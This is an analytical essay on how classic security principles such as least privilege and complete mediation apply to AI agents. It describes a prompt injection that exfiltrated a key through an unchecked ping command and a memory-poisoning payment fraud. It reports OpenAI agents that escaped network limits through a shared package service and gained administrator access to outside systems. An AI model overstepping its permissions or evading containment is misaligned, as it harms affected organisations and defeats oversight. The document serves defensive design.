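Least privilege carries over to agents, but someone has to apply it separately to each task. A payroll program only does payroll, so an administrator can work out its permissions once. An agent may match invoices in the morning and book travel in the afternoon, and permissions chosen at installation will be too broad for one job or too narrow for the other. Microsoft describes how excess permissions build up when a team gives an agent a broad role for reading data, later grants it more write access than it needs to fix the problems it finds, and never revisits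 the decision. Microsoft recommends a minimal permanent role, with extra permissions that expire when the work is done.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires checking every access, applies unchanged to agents. They also distrusted reusing the result of an earlier check, which is what a "don't ask again" button does. It is hard, though, to find every route by which an agent can act. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, other companies and several universities, describes an attack on Claude Code that used "ping", a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Text planted in a code file led the agent to read a secret key and ping an address containing it. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran ping without asking. Looking up the address was enough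 to send the key to the attacker's server, and a rule about the command could not control the network request it caused.

Denying by default means that a call goes ahead only if some rule allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this because a faulty rule that grants access refuses something legitimate and somebody soon notices, whereas a faulty rule that forbids access can let things through unnoticed for years. Wrong refusals are less likely to be noticed when the caller is an agent, because it may finish the job with another tool. The principle still holds, but the check should report its refusals to a person as well as to the agent.

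Requiring two parties for a sensitive act helps only if they don't make the same mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder's example was a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys, so deceiving one keyholder isn't enough to open it. In an example from Sotiropoulos's *Agentic Security* (2026), a false entry in an assistant's memory leads it to tell a finance employee that a supplier payment is safe because it meets the company's policy. The payment is fraudulent, but the employee relies on the assistant's judgement and approves it.

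In Anthropic's study, professional testers caught six of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed. They would have caught roughly 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to spot too. Two models may share even more weaknesses than a person and a model do, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites attacks designed to get past both an agent's model and its guard.

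Simplicity carries over less well. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line, because normal use doesn't reveal a flaw that grants too much access. The program that checks calls in ToolFence can meet that standard, but a model that writes policies or reviews calls can't, since no precise specification exists of what it will allow. Most of the systems that fit permissions to a task use such a model somewhere, so they give up some simplicity to get narrower permissions.

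In the 1975 paper, ease of use, or "psychological acceptability", means that people should apply the protection correctly as a matter of routine and that it should match their own idea of what they want to protect. An agent's user thinks "pay my bill", while the check needs a tool, a recipient and an amount. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose a design called AgentSandbox to spare users this translation. It creates a temporary agent for each task, gives that agent only the data the task needs and discards it afterwards. The system also adjusts its own rules for sharing data according to how earlier tasks turned out, which is easier for the user but makes the rules harder to inspect.

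### What the principles assume about programs

These principles assume that the program holding the permissions has a function known in advance, keeps its instructions separate from its data, and stops when the system refuses it something. They also assume that its users understand what they have allowed. Agents depart from all four assumptions, though ordinary software never met them perfectly.

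An Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and chooses its permissions from a list that the operating system defines. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent has no such developer, because the user describes a new job each time and the job may change as the agent learns more. Web browsers face a similar problem, since they run code that their makers have never seen. They confine each site's code and let site owners list the sources from which their pages may load scripts. Agents can't easily copy this solution, because a script arrives from a known web address, while a sentence in an agent's working text often has no reliable record of who wrote it.

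Ordinary software took decades to separate instructions from data. Computers store both in the same memory, and attackers exploited this by sending data that the machine ran as code. Modern processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both. This blocks the simplest of these attacks, but an attacker can still string together pieces of code that the program already contains. Language models have no equivalent barrier. Better separation in these models would likewise block many prompt injections but, as with CaMeL's fixed plan, not the misdirected bill payment.

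Agents differ most from the software they replace in that they may not stop when refused permission. Security engineers have always expected intruders to look for another way in, but they have not usually had to expect it of their own programs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents worked in separate isolated environments, and network restrictions blocked direct connections to the internet, but they could all use a shared service that supplied software packages. They used it to communicate with one another and to send requests outside. While pursuing their evaluation tasks, and without direction from an outside attacker, they compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

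The researchers see this as a failure to apply the old principles, not as evidence against them. The package service could make requests that the agents could not, and its shared storage connected environments that should have been separate. Saltzer and Schroeder had advised designers to share as few mechanisms as possible between users, because any shared mechanism might carry information from one to another, so the researchers' defence has some force here. It is still a little too convenient, since one can describe almost any escape afterwards as a check that somebody forgot. The incident also gives a practical reason to test an agent's limits as if the agent were hostile, because an agent can find gaps that an ordinary program would never have stumbled on.

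The last assumption, that users understand permissions, had failed well before agents arrived. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of online survey respondents could answer all three questions about what permissions meant. Agents ask for permission much more often, which adds approval fatigue to the problem.

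### Unused permissions before agents

Ordinary software has also fallen short of least privilege. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) compared the permissions that 940 Android apps requested with the functions their code called. About a third of the apps requested more permissions than they used, often only one more. The researchers found signs that developers were trying to follow least privilege but had poor documentation.

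Cloud accounts, which companies use to run software on rented computers, were much worse. In its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks* report, Microsoft found that people and programs used just 1% of the permissions they had. Microsoft sells tools for trimming permissions, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The figure looks extreme partly because cloud platforms divide access into thousands of small permissions, and a single broad role can include a large share of them.

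| What researchers measured | Excess |
|---|---|
| Android apps that requested a permission they did not use (2011) | About a third |
| Permissions that cloud accounts held but did not use (2023) | 99% |
| Functions that ChatGPT's Gmail connector could call but did not need (2025) | 18 of 50 |
| Tools that AgenTRIM left available and the agent did not use (2026) | About 75% |

These figures count different things, so they can't show whether agents hold more excess permissions than older software, but they do show that the problem carried over to agents. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, reported that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The cloud figure suggests that people can accept the principle for decades without following it closely.

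Excess permissions are more dangerous in agents than in ordinary software. If a phone app holds a permission that its code never uses, the permission does nothing until somebody alters the app or takes control of it. An agent's actions aren't fixed in code, so it can use a spare permission as soon as it reads planted instructions to do so or a tool fails, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token for managing domains. In the earlier comparison between q × D and m × L, this means that m, the probability that someone or something misuses an unneeded permission, is higher for an agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that agents inherit the security concerns of ordinary software and increase the need for the old principles.

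### One layer among several

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends least privilege alongside model training, attack detectors, isolated environments and human oversight. The Forum values fixed limits on tools because text planted by an attacker can't override them, and because they determine how much damage a successful attack can do. It is less sure about granting each permission only when a task needs it and withdrawing it immediately afterwards. Many people want agents for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and might not want to renew the same permission each time. The Forum lists this as an open research question.

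Microsoft also recommends several layers, including a separate identity for each agent, different roles for reading and writing, and a fast way to cancel an agent's credentials. It advises companies to examine permissions together, since the greatest risk often comes from combining roles that each seem reasonable. Surapani and colleagues likewise list the lack of limits on combined access among the main gaps in existing mechanisms.

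*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes 11 real attacks that suggest some limits of least privilege on its own. In their summary, the researchers identify a failure of least privilege in six of the attacks and a failure to control the flow of information in all 11. The first count could be seven, because they also blame excess privilege when discussing another of the attacks, which planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The researchers chose the cases as illustrations and did not test whether the missing safeguards would have worked. Still, the pattern is consistent with the problem that permitted actions can be harmful in combination.

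### OWASP's least agency

In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the first list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. OWASP adds "least agency" to least privilege. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Permissions may not be enough because, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

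In an example from Sotiropoulos, a tool accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's text leads the agent to treat current records as old, so it deletes them and then sends the summary and the affected data outside the company. The agent had permission to make all of those calls. Least privilege might limit which records the tool can reach. Least agency would replace the model's judgment of what counts as old with a fixed rule in the tool, such as deleting only records more than seven years old. The agent could still start the clean-up, but an attacker's text could no longer change which records count as old.

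That example also shows how much least agency and least privilege overlap, because a fixed age limit is a restriction on the tool's arguments. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists least agency beside least privilege among OWASP's remedies for tool misuse, and the remedy consists largely of limits on each tool's scope, rate of use and network destinations. The new term is most useful when it prompts a designer to ask whether a model needs to make a decision. Reach(P) shrinks if ordinary code can make the decision instead, but not if the designer merely tells the agent to be less independent. Autonomy also has no agreed unit, so excess autonomy is harder to identify than an unnecessary tool.

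### Harms that depend on the model

Some harms give a permission check almost no basis for blocking them, as in Anthropic's blackmail experiment and the test with mislabelled transcripts. Preventing such harms therefore arguably depends on how the model behaves. Pandey and colleagues' tests give this view some support, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the calendar leak that single-run monitors miss.

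*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce every limit outside it, because attackers have repeatedly got past defences that depend on a model's training. Saltzer and Schroeder drew a related distinction in 1975 between mechanisms that prevent mistakes and mechanisms that protect. They wrote that a mechanism users can deliberately bypass may stop many accidents but has little value against an attack. A model's trained behaviour seems mostly to be a way of preventing mistakes.

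The two positions conflict less than they appear to because they concern different harms. The researchers who distrust the model define a security violation as an action the policy prohibits, and they don't try to address deception or error in the actions it allows. They also admit that enforcing a policy doesn't show that it matches what the user wanted. When even the narrowest workable policy must permit a harmful action, better behaviour by the model is one of the few remedies left, along with caps, delays and checks elsewhere.

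Rules have an advantage when the system changes. If a company tightens a policy and the check works correctly, everything the old policy excluded stays excluded. A new version of a model, however, may behave better on average and still lose a good behavior that the old version had.

### Guidance from governments

Official advice mostly endorses the old principles, and much of it is still provisional. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from the US standards agency, is a draft concept paper on identifying agents and deciding what they may do. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that, if the project goes ahead, it should lead to a practical guide based on commercially available products. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre's article on prompt injection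 recommends limits and also suggests that language models may be a poor choice for some tasks.

The companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists least privilege first among ten principles, ahead of traceable identity, audit records and human oversight. It also describes government measures on identity and logging. Singapore's framework for agents calls for identity management that can track each agent and establish who is accountable for it. A 2026 guide from China's internet regulator proposes a central register of agents. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, although that rule wasn't written specifically for agents. Identities and logs help investigators work out which agent did what, and an identity gives administrators something to attach permissions to, but neither narrows those permissions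 by itself.

The companion report stresses that developers can't enforce least privilege alone, because whoever installs an agent often decides what it can reach. This matters especially for open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which anyone can run on their own computer. Huawei Cloud warns that OpenClaw runs with all the user's permissions when installed without isolation, so an attacker who takes over the agent controls the whole machine. It recommends putting the agent on a separate private network and cautions users "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".
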